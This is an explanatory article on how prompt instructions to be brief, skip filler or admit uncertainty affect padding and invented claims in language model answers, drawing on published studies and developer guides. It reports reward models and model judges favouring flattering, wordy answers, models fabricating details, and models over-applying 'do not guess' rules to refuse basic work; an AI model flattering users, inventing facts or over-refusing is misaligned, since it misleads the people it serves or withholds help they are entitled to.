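# Effect of prompt instructions on padding and fabrication in language model answers

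## What padding and fabrication are, and which instructions are meant to prevent them

Padding and fabrication are two faults in the answers of language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Padding is text that an editor could cut from an answer without losing information the reader asked for, such as a compliment on the question, a restatement of it, or a closing summary. Fabrication is a specific claim that the model presents as fact but that is false or has no basis, such as a made-up date or book. It is one kind of hallucination, a broader term that also covers errors such as a summary that misreports a document. Users and developers try to prevent both faults with prompt instructions, sentences that tell the model how to answer. The faults are hardest to prevent this way when the model answers from its own knowledge, with no search engine or supplied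 document to check against.

Padding and fabrication are easy to confuse because a wordy answer often looks unreliable too, but they are separate faults, and fixing one may not fix the other. For example, a user might ask for a short biography of Edda Varnholt, a fictional geologist who was born in Lübeck in 1911, studied at Kiel, mapped the peat bogs of Jutland and never won a prize. One model might reply that Varnholt was a geologist, that her story still inspires, and that her life holds lessons for everyone. Nearly all of that is padding, but it contains no invented fact about her life. Another might reply "Geologist, winner of a royal medal in 1952", which has no padding but includes a made-up medal.

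### Post-training and the system prompt

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives the example of an unfinished sentence about a dog that jumped over something, where the model assigns a probability of 0.77 to "fence", 0.12 to "ledge" and 0.03 to "blanket". In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on sample answers and on people's judgments of which of two answers they prefer. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it affects every conversation, including how long answers are by default and how readily the model declines a question.

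A prompt instruction can appear in the user's message or in the system prompt, which an application's developer places before the conversation and the user normally does not see. It works on top of the defaults from post-training without changing the model's weights, so the same instruction may have a large effect on one model and little on its successor. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as tending toward detailed, formatted responses. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, in a copy from December 2026, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default and advises developers to revisit any "be concise" line in their system prompts.

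### Checking an answer claim by claim

A short factual question has one right answer, and a grader can mark the reply as right, wrong or missing. A biography is harder to grade, since a single sentence can be half true. Researchers therefore cut long answers into atomic claims, short statements that carry one piece of information each. Suppose the full reply about Varnholt runs as follows:

> What a fascinating person to ask about! Edda Varnholt was a geologist, born in Lübeck in 1911. She studied at Göttingen, mapped the peat bogs of Jutland and won a royal medal in 1952. Her legacy continues to inspire.

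The checker is often a second language model with a fixed prompt, and sometimes a person. It splits the text and rewrites each piece so that it makes sense alone, with the name in place of "she". That gives six claims: Varnholt was a geologist; she was born in Lübeck; she was born in 1911; she studied at Göttingen; she mapped the peat bogs of Jutland; she won a royal medal in 1952. The opening and closing sentences yield nothing checkable and drop out. The checker then looks for evidence on each claim in a chosen reference, such as an encyclopedia or a set of search results, and labels the claim supported or unsupported. Factual precision is the share of supported claims:

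**factual precision = supported atomic claims ÷ all atomic claims in the answer**

Four of the six Varnholt claims are true, so if the reference records her life fully, the precision is 4/6, or 67%. Researchers can average this figure across a set of answers.

Precision depends on the reference used to check the claims. When an encyclopedia doesn't cover a point, which happens more often with minor figures, a true claim gets the same label as an invented one. Precision also depends on which claims are counted. If the model adds that Lübeck is a German city, that Jutland is a peninsula, that peat forms in bogs and that geologists study rocks, precision rises to 8/10, or 80%, even though both fabrications are still there. Factual padding like this makes an answer look more accurate than it is, which is a reason to report the number of unsupported claims as well as their share. Precision also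 doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer consisting only of "Edda Varnholt was a geologist" scores 100%.

Coverage, which fills that gap, is the share of a set of short questions that the model answers, or the share of the original information that remains in a long answer after an instruction is applied. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and over-abstention means declining a question that the model would have answered correctly.

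Two 2025 models had similar accuracy but very different rates of abstention and error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Coverage, the share of questions attempted, was therefore 99% for o4-mini and 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Of the questions they attempted, o4-mini got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini ahead, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. Because these are different models, the gap doesn't measure what a prompt instruction can do. The figures also don't measure over-abstention. To measure that, OpenAI would have to make gpt-5-thinking-mini answer the questions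 it declined and count how many it got right.

To abstain in the right places, a model needs some signal of its own reliability. One such signal is confidence, the probability it assigns to a claim being right. Researchers estimate confidence from token probabilities or have the model state it in words. A token probability of 0.77 for "fence" is the probability that "fence" comes next, not that a dog jumped over a fence. If a fact can be phrased in several ways, its probability is also spread across those phrasings. Outsiders cannot get token probabilities for some recent models. OpenAI, for example, lists them among the parameters that developers must remove when they move to GPT-6.2. Another method is repeated sampling. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends running the same prompt several times and treating disagreement between the outputs as a possible sign of hallucination.

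A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. A calibrated model can still fail to separate true claims from false ones, because that requires giving the false claims lower confidence. If a model gave each of the six Varnholt claims 67% confidence, it would be well calibrated on that answer, but those equal scores would give no reason to drop the medal rather than the birthplace.

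### Five kinds of instruction

The instructions that people use against padding and fabrication fall into five kinds, which differ in what they require of the model.

| Instruction | Typical wording | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Be brief | "Answer in two sentences." | Control the length of its output |
| Leave out filler | "No introduction and no closing summary." | Recognise text that adds nothing the reader asked for |
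| Say "I don't know" if unsure | "If you are unsure, say 'I don't know'." | Judge whether it can answer the question as a whole |
| Include only claims you are confident of | "Leave out any detail you are not sure about." | Judge each claim separately and drop the weak ones |
| Answer only above a stated confidence | "Include a claim only if you are at least 75% sure." | Put a number on its confidence, and have that number match its accuracy |

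Instructions to be brief are the least demanding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* includes a sample limit of three to six sentences, or at most five bullets, for a typical answer, and two sentences for a yes-or-no question with a short explanation. A model can keep to such a limit without identifying which of its claims are true, so it may cut true claims and keep an invented one.

To leave out filler, a model has to judge what is relevant, but not what is true. Some instructions replace that judgment with a list of forbidden words. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI offers a sample instruction against phrases such as "Bottom Line:", "delve" and "it's worth noting", as well as canned transitions and vague qualifiers. Banning qualifiers could remove useful information about confidence. "Probably" is padding when a model writes it before every claim, but if the model writes it only before the shaky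 claims, removing it makes them look as firm as the rest.

The other three instructions work only if the model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, and researchers have to measure that ability separately for each model. "I don't know" suits a question with one answer, because the model has to decide only once whether it knows. In a biography, the model has to decide again at every detail, often in the middle of a sentence, and still write readable prose with what is left. A numerical threshold also requires the model to give different confidence levels to what it knows and what it doesn't, since a model that reports 90% for nearly everything will satisfy the instruction but filter out almost nothing.

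### One biography under five instructions

The Varnholt biography shows the differences. Suppose the model is 95% confident that she was a geologist, 90% that she mapped the bogs of Jutland, 80% that she was born in Lübeck, 70% that she studied at Göttingen, 60% that she was born in 1911 and 30% that she won the medal. The claims about Göttingen and the medal are fabricated. The answers below are illustrations, not model output. The last column shows how many of the original reply's four true claims remain.

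| Instruction | Answer | Factual precision | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The full reply quoted above | 4/6 (67%) | 4 of 4 |
| Be brief | "Edda Varnholt, born in 1911, was a geologist who won a royal medal in 1952." | 2/3 (67%) | 2 of 4 |
| Leave out filler | The full reply without its first and last sentences | 4/6 (67%) | 4 of 4 |
| Say "I don't know" if unsure | "I don't know enough about Edda Varnholt to write her biography." | Undefined, as there are no claims | 0 of 4 |
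| Include only claims you are confident of | "Edda Varnholt was a geologist, born in Lübeck. She studied at Göttingen and mapped the peat bogs of Jutland." | 3/4 (75%) | 3 of 4 |
| Include a claim only if at least 75% sure | "Edda Varnholt was a geologist, born in Lübeck, who mapped the peat bogs of Jutland." | 3/3 (100%) | 3 of 4 |

The brief answer is much shorter than the original, but the same proportion of its claims is false. It has one fewer fabrication only because it makes fewer claims overall. Removing the filler makes the reply read better but leaves both fabrications in place. Answering "I don't know" removes both fabrications along with four true claims. A model that had high enough confidence about who Varnholt was could easily have given all six claims instead, including the one about the medal.

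The instruction to include only confident claims left the model to decide what "confident" means. Its cutoff in this example fell somewhere between 60% and 70%, so the answer included Göttingen and left out a correct birth year. The explicit threshold raised the cutoff to 75%. If the model is calibrated, the average confidence of the claims it keeps is also the share that should be correct over many such answers, which is about 71% for all six claims and 88% for the three that pass the threshold. The error-free result in the last row depends on the confidence values chosen for the example. If the model had been 85% confident in Göttingen, the fabrication would have passed the threshold too.

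### What the developers advise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish prompting advice relevant to fabrication, but none of the guides below gives figures for how much an instruction reduces it.

The plainest endorsement of "I don't know" comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A November 2026 copy of its guidance lists explicit permission to admit uncertainty first among its basic strategies and claims that this "can drastically reduce false information". The guidance reports no error rates with and without the instruction, no test questions and no version of Claude, so readers can't check whether the reduction is drastic. In the sample prompt, the user supplies a report on a possible company acquisition and tells Claude to say so if it is unsure of any aspect or if the report lacks the necessary information. This is a different task from answering without a document, because the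 model can look for gaps in a supplied document but not in its own knowledge.

Anthropic's older *Minimizing hallucinations* is closer to the case of a model without documents. Its sample system prompt tells Claude to answer as well as it can and to say "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" if it is unsure, and the user then asks for the capital of Burkina Faso. Anthropic also recommended telling Claude to answer only if it is very confident, which sets a threshold in words instead of numbers. It gave no measurements for that either. In an October 2025 copy of its advice, Anthropic added a warning that its techniques reduce hallucinations but don't eliminate them, and told readers to validate critical information.

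OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 has no advice on saying "I don't know". The nearest equivalents are in its guides to earlier models. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI suggested the line "Never fabricate exact figures, line numbers, or external references when you are uncertain." When facts may have changed recently and the model has no search tool, OpenAI's sample prompt tells it to answer in general terms and say that details may have changed. Making a claim vaguer is a third way of handling doubt, besides declining to answer and leaving the claim out. OpenAI says the guide's recommendations come from internal testing and customer feedback, but it doesn't report results for this one.

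OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* extends the ban on invention to names, metrics and customer outcomes in drafts such as slides and launch copy, and recommends placeholders or clearly labelled assumptions where support is missing. Its suggested template for complex prompts also has a place for rules on when to abstain. But the guide warns against words like "never" except for rules that must always hold, and prefers decision rules where the model has to use judgment. Deciding whether a claim is uncertain takes judgment, so by that advice "never fabricate when you are uncertain" lacks the harder part of the instruction, a rule for deciding what counts as uncertain.

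Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, in a copy from January 2026, warns that a model asked about an obscure place, or asked to perform an action it cannot perform, may produce plausible but incorrect information to satisfy the request. Google recommends a two-step prompt in which the model first verifies that it has the information or capability, and answers "No Info" and stops if it does not. This is an "I don't know" instruction that puts the check first, and it relies on the same ability to recognise a gap. Google also cautions that a model may apply a blanket "do not guess" or "do not infer" so broadly that it fails at basic arithmetic or at combining facts from a document. In a complex request, the model may drop prohibitions and word limits that appear too early, so Google recommends placing them at the end.

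Google's general guide to prompting, in a copy from June 2026, lists "relying on models to generate factual information" among the things to avoid, but it offers no prompt wording to prevent fabrication.

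## Whether instructions to be brief or skip filler remove padding

Telling a model how many words to use shortens its answers, and some 2026 models keep to a short range every time. It is harder to show that the missing words were padding. When researchers asked models from 2023 and 2024 to be as concise as possible, many answers still contained unnecessary words. The effect of banning filler is even harder to assess, because tests of brevity usually vary the length of an answer rather than the kind of text the model may leave out.

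### Why models pad

Padding comes partly from post-training on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers by how well people would like them, and then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. If longer answers score higher, the assistant learns to write longer ones, whether or not the extra text is useful.

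*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in preference data, reward models and the answers produced after training. It used Llama 7B, a small model from 2023, and three sets of preference data. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of pairs from WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions, 59.6% of pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and 63.1% of pairs from conversations with machine-generated preferences. These shares were only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The link with length was much stronger in the reward models, where the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three sets, respectively. After training, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on the technical questions and from 59 to 94 in the conversations.

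Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the higher score came from length alone by comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% for the conversations and 53% for the technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A simulated panel of judges, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, compared with 58% for standard training. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may favour long answers. Length also does not fully explain the result, because the answers trained on the formula did nearly as well with an average of 118 tokens, about half as many as after standard training.

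A longer answer may contain more information, so a preference for length is not necessarily a preference for padding. To separate the two, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model write a wordier version of an existing answer. Reward models and language models acting as judges chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The researchers ran the same kind of test for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and had people judge 100 pairs for each of the five features. On average, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to (+0.36).

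The wordier versions also added some information, however. In one published example, the original answer lists three benefits of exercise, and the longer version adds jogging, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a drop in cortisol. Some readers would want those details. Flattery is a clearer case of padding, because a line such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" contains no information about exercise. The three language models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who relies on such judges in post-training could therefore end up with an assistant that compliments questions more than its users would like.

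### How much models pad without an instruction

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured how much models write when nobody tells them to be brief. Their test, YapBench, has 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough. Sixty are unclear messages such as "help", "42" or a row of punctuation marks, 126 are factual questions, and 118 ask for a single line of code or a single command. For each prompt the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They then sent the prompts to 76 models without a system prompt and counted the extra characters:

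**excess length = characters in the model's answer − characters in the shortest sufficient answer**

An answer shorter than the reference answer scores zero. For the question "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", the reference answer is "Jupiter", which has 7 characters. The sentence "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 50 characters, so its excess length is 43. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median excess lengths on the three kinds of prompt. Six of the 76 models scored as follows.

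| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six, had the lowest score of all 76 models, and GPT-5.2 came ninth. Most of the gap between their scores, 22.7 and 86.8, comes from the unclear messages, where GPT-5.2 tended to guess at a meaning instead of just asking for clarification. On factual questions the two models differ by only 13.5 characters, and GPT-5.2's typical excess is about as long as the sentence about Jupiter.

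Newer models tended to be slightly wordier. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. That is too little to predict how wordy a given new model will be. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier.

The excess is also only an approximate measure of padding. Borisov and colleagues did not check whether answers were correct, reasoning that almost any assistant can answer such easy prompts. A short wrong answer would therefore score well. They also counted everything beyond the minimum as excess, including text that some readers would want. When asked for the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by low precipitation. Many people expect the answer to be the Sahara, and for them the explanation is part of a good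 answer.

### Asking for a concise answer

Asking older models to be concise only partly removed padding. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions with correct answers of at most three words. The prompt told each model to "generate as concisely as possible, use a single phrase if possible", and the researchers counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. Averaged over five sets of questions, the reported share of verbose answers ranged from 13.62% for Llama 3 70B to 74.19% for Mistral 7B. The Mistral 7B figure conflicts with the paper's results for the five sets, which range from 41.40% to 63.81% and average 53.63%. The share was 29.39% for GPT-4o, 26.47% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18.24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

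In four of the five sets, the model also received a long text, with average lengths ranging from about 3,600 to about 70,000 words depending on the set. The fifth set adapts MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, by offering the multiple-choice options as hints, and it comes closest to testing answers from memory. On that set, 9.20% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were verbose, compared with 15.00% for GPT-4o, 26.40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 57.40% for Mistral 7B.

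These percentages measure the wordiness that remained after the instruction, and Zhang and colleagues report no run without it. Without the instruction, GPT-4o might have given verbose answers to nearly every question, or to barely more than 29% of them. YapBench can't provide the missing baseline because it used different questions and a different measure.

For six combinations of model and question set, the researchers read the verbose answers that were not fully correct and sorted them into five types.

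| Type | What the question asked for | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The size of a dataset | 3029 | It is very large |
| Repeating the question | The genus with more species, Dracula or Pistacia | Dracula | Pistacia has more species |
| Listing several answers | The costumes that some teenagers have to wear | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit |
| Extra detail | The fastest runner over 40 yards in the NFL | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds |
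| Extra formatting | A type of activity | alleged phenomena | "Disappearances folklore" |

Only some of this is padding. An editor could cut "has more species" without losing anything, but "It is very large" is a vague answer in place of a number, and "Pig, donkey, rabbit" is three guesses. The mix of types also varied widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated the question in 67.86% of the answers that the researchers sorted on MMLU, and listed several answers in 47.62% of those on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. The researchers sorted only answers that were at least partly wrong, so the types don't describe the padding around correct answers.

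The three-token cutoff is also strict. A long name may exceed it by itself, and "Disappearances folklore" counts as verbose although it is only two words. But the researchers inspected 30 samples from each set and concluded that every answer over the cutoff in those samples was wordier than necessary.

Verbose answers were usually less accurate too. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by recall, the share of the correct answer's tokens that appear in the model's answer. The largest gap was on Qasper, where Llama 3 70B's concise answers scored 55.79% and its verbose ones 28.19%. The average gap across all models and datasets was 12.07 points. In a few cases the verbose answers scored higher, including by 9.15 points for Claude 3 Haiku on one dataset. Extra words can raise an answer's recall but never lower it, so the scoring, if anything, favoured the verbose answers.

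The extra words did not necessarily cause the errors, because the verbose and concise answers were replies to different questions, and hard questions may produce both wordiness and mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions, getting 90% right, and 100 hard ones, getting 30% right, and that length makes no difference to either rate. If it is verbose on 10 of the easy questions and 60 of the hard ones, its concise answers will be 72% correct and its verbose answers 39% correct. This 33-point gap is larger than any in the study, yet shortening the answers would not correct any of them. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers have to vary it on the same questions, as experiments on brevity and false claims do.

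The study's data on uncertainty fit this explanation. For three open models, the researchers used perplexity, which is higher when a model gives its own words a lower probability. For one closed model, they used a score based on how much repeated answers to the same question differ. In all four models, uncertainty rose with the length of the answer, most sharply at around three tokens. The researchers suggest that when no informative first word stands out, the model starts with a safe one, such as a word from the question, and then has to finish the sentence. If so, an instruction to be brief can shorten the answer but doesn't resolve the uncertainty that caused the padding. For example, a model that replies "It is very large" because it can't find the number 3029 still won't find it when told to be brief.

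Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a method other than changing the prompt, in which a stronger model made a second attempt whenever an answer was verbose. On Qasper, 63.81% of answers were verbose with Mistral 7B alone and 31.79% with GPT-4o alone. When GPT-4o retried the questions that Mistral 7B had answered verbosely, 16.60% of the final answers were verbose.

### Setting a word limit

A word limit is easier to test than a general request for concision, because a program can count the words. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared image critiques that models wrote with and without a limit. Without one, the models typically wrote 240 to 397 words, three to seven times as much as people did. When the prompt asked for 50 to 150 words, 80.1% of the critiques fell within the range, and the rest were all too long. A second version of the prompt lowered the share to 63.3%. Three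 older and smaller models complied less than half the time, but GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B always did, so a single sentence in the prompt cut the length of their critiques by more than a third.

An earlier test found a similar advantage for large models. *BeLLMan* (2025) had models summarise 100 research papers to target lengths of 100 to 1,000 words. Within a model family, the larger models generally came closer to the target, and GPT-4o came closest overall. Of three wordings tested on Gemma 3 27B, asking for a summary "in exactly N words" worked best.

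Models keep to an upper limit much better than they match an exact length. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on targets from 16 to 8,192 words, in English and Chinese, and scored each answer from 0 to 100. For exact lengths, the score falls faster when an answer is too short than when it is too long, because a reader can delete surplus text. With a target of 100 words, an answer of 120 words scores 67 and an answer of 80 words scores 37. Only three models averaged 60 or more on exact lengths, and the best, o3-mini, reached 75.4. When the prompt asked for "at most" a given length, 19 of the 26 scored above 90. GPT-4o, for example, scored 49.1 on exact lengths and 97.0 on upper limits.

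Those high scores are weak evidence about padding, however, because a model can meet a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 words with an ordinary 300-word answer full of filler. The average therefore includes many limits that required no restraint. The researchers also found that models could not accurately estimate how many words they had already written, which probably explains the low scores for exact lengths.

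The wording of a length limit also affects how well models obey it. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and phrased the requirement in several ways. They used 100 short tasks, with three attempts at each. Their main results, which leave out two Gemini models, include the following.

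| Wording | Answers with the exact length | Average error in words |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | 2.96 |

Half of the answers missed the target even with the plainest wording, but the average error was less than one word, which few users would notice. The drop to 28.9% was due more to the structure of the whole sentence than to the word "avoid". "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" reached 46.9%, close to the plain version, while in a further test on nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end reached only 36.7%, against 54.9% for the plain wording. This result is compatible with Google's advice to put word limits at the end of a complex request,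 because that advice is about where the instruction goes in the prompt, and the test moved the number within the instruction.

Long documents are a harder case, even for current models. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) asked twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, to turn a packet of documents into a military planning brief of at most 3,000 words. The prompt stated the limit, and the researchers enforced it before grading. Only 285 briefs, roughly half of those in the main test, stayed under the limit.

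In the same test, longer briefs tended to score higher because they covered more of the points on a checklist written by experts. Briefs earned nothing for style or formatting. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.70 without the limit and 0.26 with it. A tight limit on a task like this may therefore remove some of the information along with the filler.

### Banning filler, and verbosity settings

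An instruction such as "no introduction and no closing summary" names the text to remove, so in principle it could cut padding and keep everything else. None of the studies above compares the same model's answers to the same questions with and without that instruction, which is needed to measure its effect. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* comes closest, with a request for the most concise answer possible, but that request didn't mention introductions or summaries, and the study had no comparison run. A word count wouldn't be enough to measure the effect, because a model can shorten an answer by dropping a fact and keeping a compliment. A test would need to count the filler and check that the answer still contains the information the reader asked for.

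One part of the wording test by Zhan and colleagues is indirectly relevant. They asked models for JSON, a structured data format, and accepted an answer only if it contained the requested fields and no surrounding prose, so even a friendly opening line made it fail. The wording of the requirement affected compliance, as it did for word counts, but in a different direction. A phrasing that works well for a word limit may therefore not be the best one for a ban on introductions.

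Some model interfaces also have a verbosity setting that developers set outside the prompt. Borisov and colleagues planned paired runs for models with such controls, but their leaderboard has pairs only for reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, so it doesn't show what a verbosity setting would do. They excluded the reasoning text from the count whenever the interface reported it separately. GPT-5.2 scored 86.8 without reasoning and 89.8 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 426.2 to 215.0, while Qwen-Plus rose from 267.3 to 800.3. Turning reasoning on or off is therefore not a dependable way to get shorter answers.

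## Whether shorter answers contain fewer invented claims

A model's shorter descriptions of a person or subject contain fewer invented claims, and those claims make up a slightly smaller share of the answer. However, most of what the shorter answers leave out is true. The effect can reverse when a question has a false premise. In a 2025 test, many models accepted more invented stories when told to be brief.

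### Precision at different lengths

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied only the answer length requested in the prompt. They asked GPT-4o (August 2024 version) for biographies of 183 people, both well-known and obscure, and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The system prompt included the instruction "Generate with around x words", where x was 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500.

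Language models then checked each atomic claim against a Wikipedia page and, if the page did not support it, against the top five results of a Google search. A claim that neither source supported counted as an error. Three people checked 786 claims, and the method's result matched their majority verdict on 89.31% of them. FActScore, an older method that uses only one Wikipedia page, matched it on 69.97%.

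In the biographies, factual precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. More than half of this decline occurred between 100 and 200 words. In the descriptions of other subjects, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

The checker disagrees with people on about one claim in ten, which is larger than either decline. If its errors are equally common at every length, they should not create a downward trend. But if longer answers contain more minor details that are true and hard to find online, the checker will mark some of those as false and exaggerate the decline.

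The length experiment also covers only GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues cite a contrary 2024 result from Zhou and colleagues, who found that longer descriptions did not lead to more hallucinations. Zhou and colleagues tested vision-language models describing images, so their result doesn't directly contradict a finding about biographies written from memory.

### How many false claims a word limit avoids

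The number of false claims can change a lot even when precision changes little. Suppose a 100-word answer makes 20 claims and a 500-word answer makes 100. Combining these assumed counts with the precision that Zhao and colleagues measured gives the following totals.

| | 100 words, 20 claims | 500 words, 100 claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in a biography | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
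| True claims in a biography | 18.9 | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| False claims about another subject | 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| True claims about another subject | 19.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 |

The long biography has more than eight times as many false claims as the short one. About half of the increase would occur even if precision stayed at 94.5%, because 100 claims would then include 5.5 false ones. The drop in precision adds four more.

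The long biography adds 80 claims, of which about 72, or just under 90%, are true. A reader who asks for 100 words instead of 500 therefore avoids about eight false claims but loses about 72 true ones.

Some of the lost information may be important. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what models leave out when they have a stored note that the user prefers short answers. The researchers divided the relevant information into critical and optional items and counted how many of each appeared in the answers.

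| Model | Median length without and with the note | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 530 and 152 words | 96% and 89% | 61% and 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 478 and 84 words | 88% and 70% | 45% and 23% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 258 and 144 words | 94% and 87% | 57% and 41% |

The researchers predicted that the models would cut critical and optional items alike, but all three protected the critical items to some extent. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out 30% of the critical items with the note, compared with 12% without it. These figures measure omissions and don't show whether the shorter answers contained fewer false claims.

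### Why precision falls with length

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline in the biographies. An early error might lead to later ones, the model might lose accuracy as the text it has already written gets longer, or it might run out of facts it has learned well, which they call facts exhaustion.

To see whether errors lead to more errors, they marked each claim as supported or unsupported and measured the correlation between the marks on nearby claims. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that errors always occur together, the correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result, and Llama 3.1 8B had a somewhat higher correlation of 0.18 between neighbours.

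The researchers then introduced factual errors into the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. In one case, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The table shows the factual precision of each part.

| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
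| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The planted errors lowered the precision of the second sentence by only half a point and did not lower the overall precision of the text after the first sentence. But the errors were mild. About 83% of the claims in the altered sentences were still correct, and a birth date that is off by a year is unlikely to make a model invent a different career. A false occupation might lower precision more.

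Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of preceding text by asking for biographies in two sections and grading only the second, which was always about 200 words on the person's career. The first section covered either early life or personal life and varied in length. The precision of the career section fell only slightly, from 92.50% to 92.26%, when the early life section grew from 100 to about 400 words. Precision rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%, when the personal life section grew from about 150 to 450 words.

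The test of facts exhaustion compared long treatments of one topic with shorter treatments of two. In the one-topic version, GPT-4o wrote 400 words about a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words about the person's career. In the two-topic version, it wrote two 400-word answers, each with about 200 words on each topic, and the second reversed the order of the topics. Both versions therefore produced 800 words, split evenly between the topics. Precision for early life and career was 86.02% with one topic per answer and 88.27% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.49% and 85.35%. Precision rose by 2.25 to 2.86 points for every pair of topics.

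This result fits facts exhaustion better than the other explanations, because the length of the whole answer stayed the same. The evidence is still indirect because, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, they could not examine GPT-4o's internal knowledge. One of their examples also fits the explanation poorly. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly stated that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, while the 100-word version dated the start of the same post to February 2010. Running out of familiar facts does not readily explain this error, because the shorter answer already included the appointment.

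Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that errors lead to more errors, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. The study used eleven open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 1.71 times as likely, rising from about 29% after a supported claim to about 50% after an unsupported one.

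That difference of about 21 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 between neighbouring claims, close to the 0.18 that Zhao and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies therefore differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. A correlation also doesn't show that one error caused the next. When a biography reaches a period about which the model has little information, several errors in a row are likely even if none influences the others.

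Chakrabarti also ran a stronger model alongside the one writing the answer and adjusted the probabilities of the next token where the two disagreed most. This lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models, which suggests that missing knowledge is not the only cause of later errors. A user can't reproduce this adjustment with a prompt.

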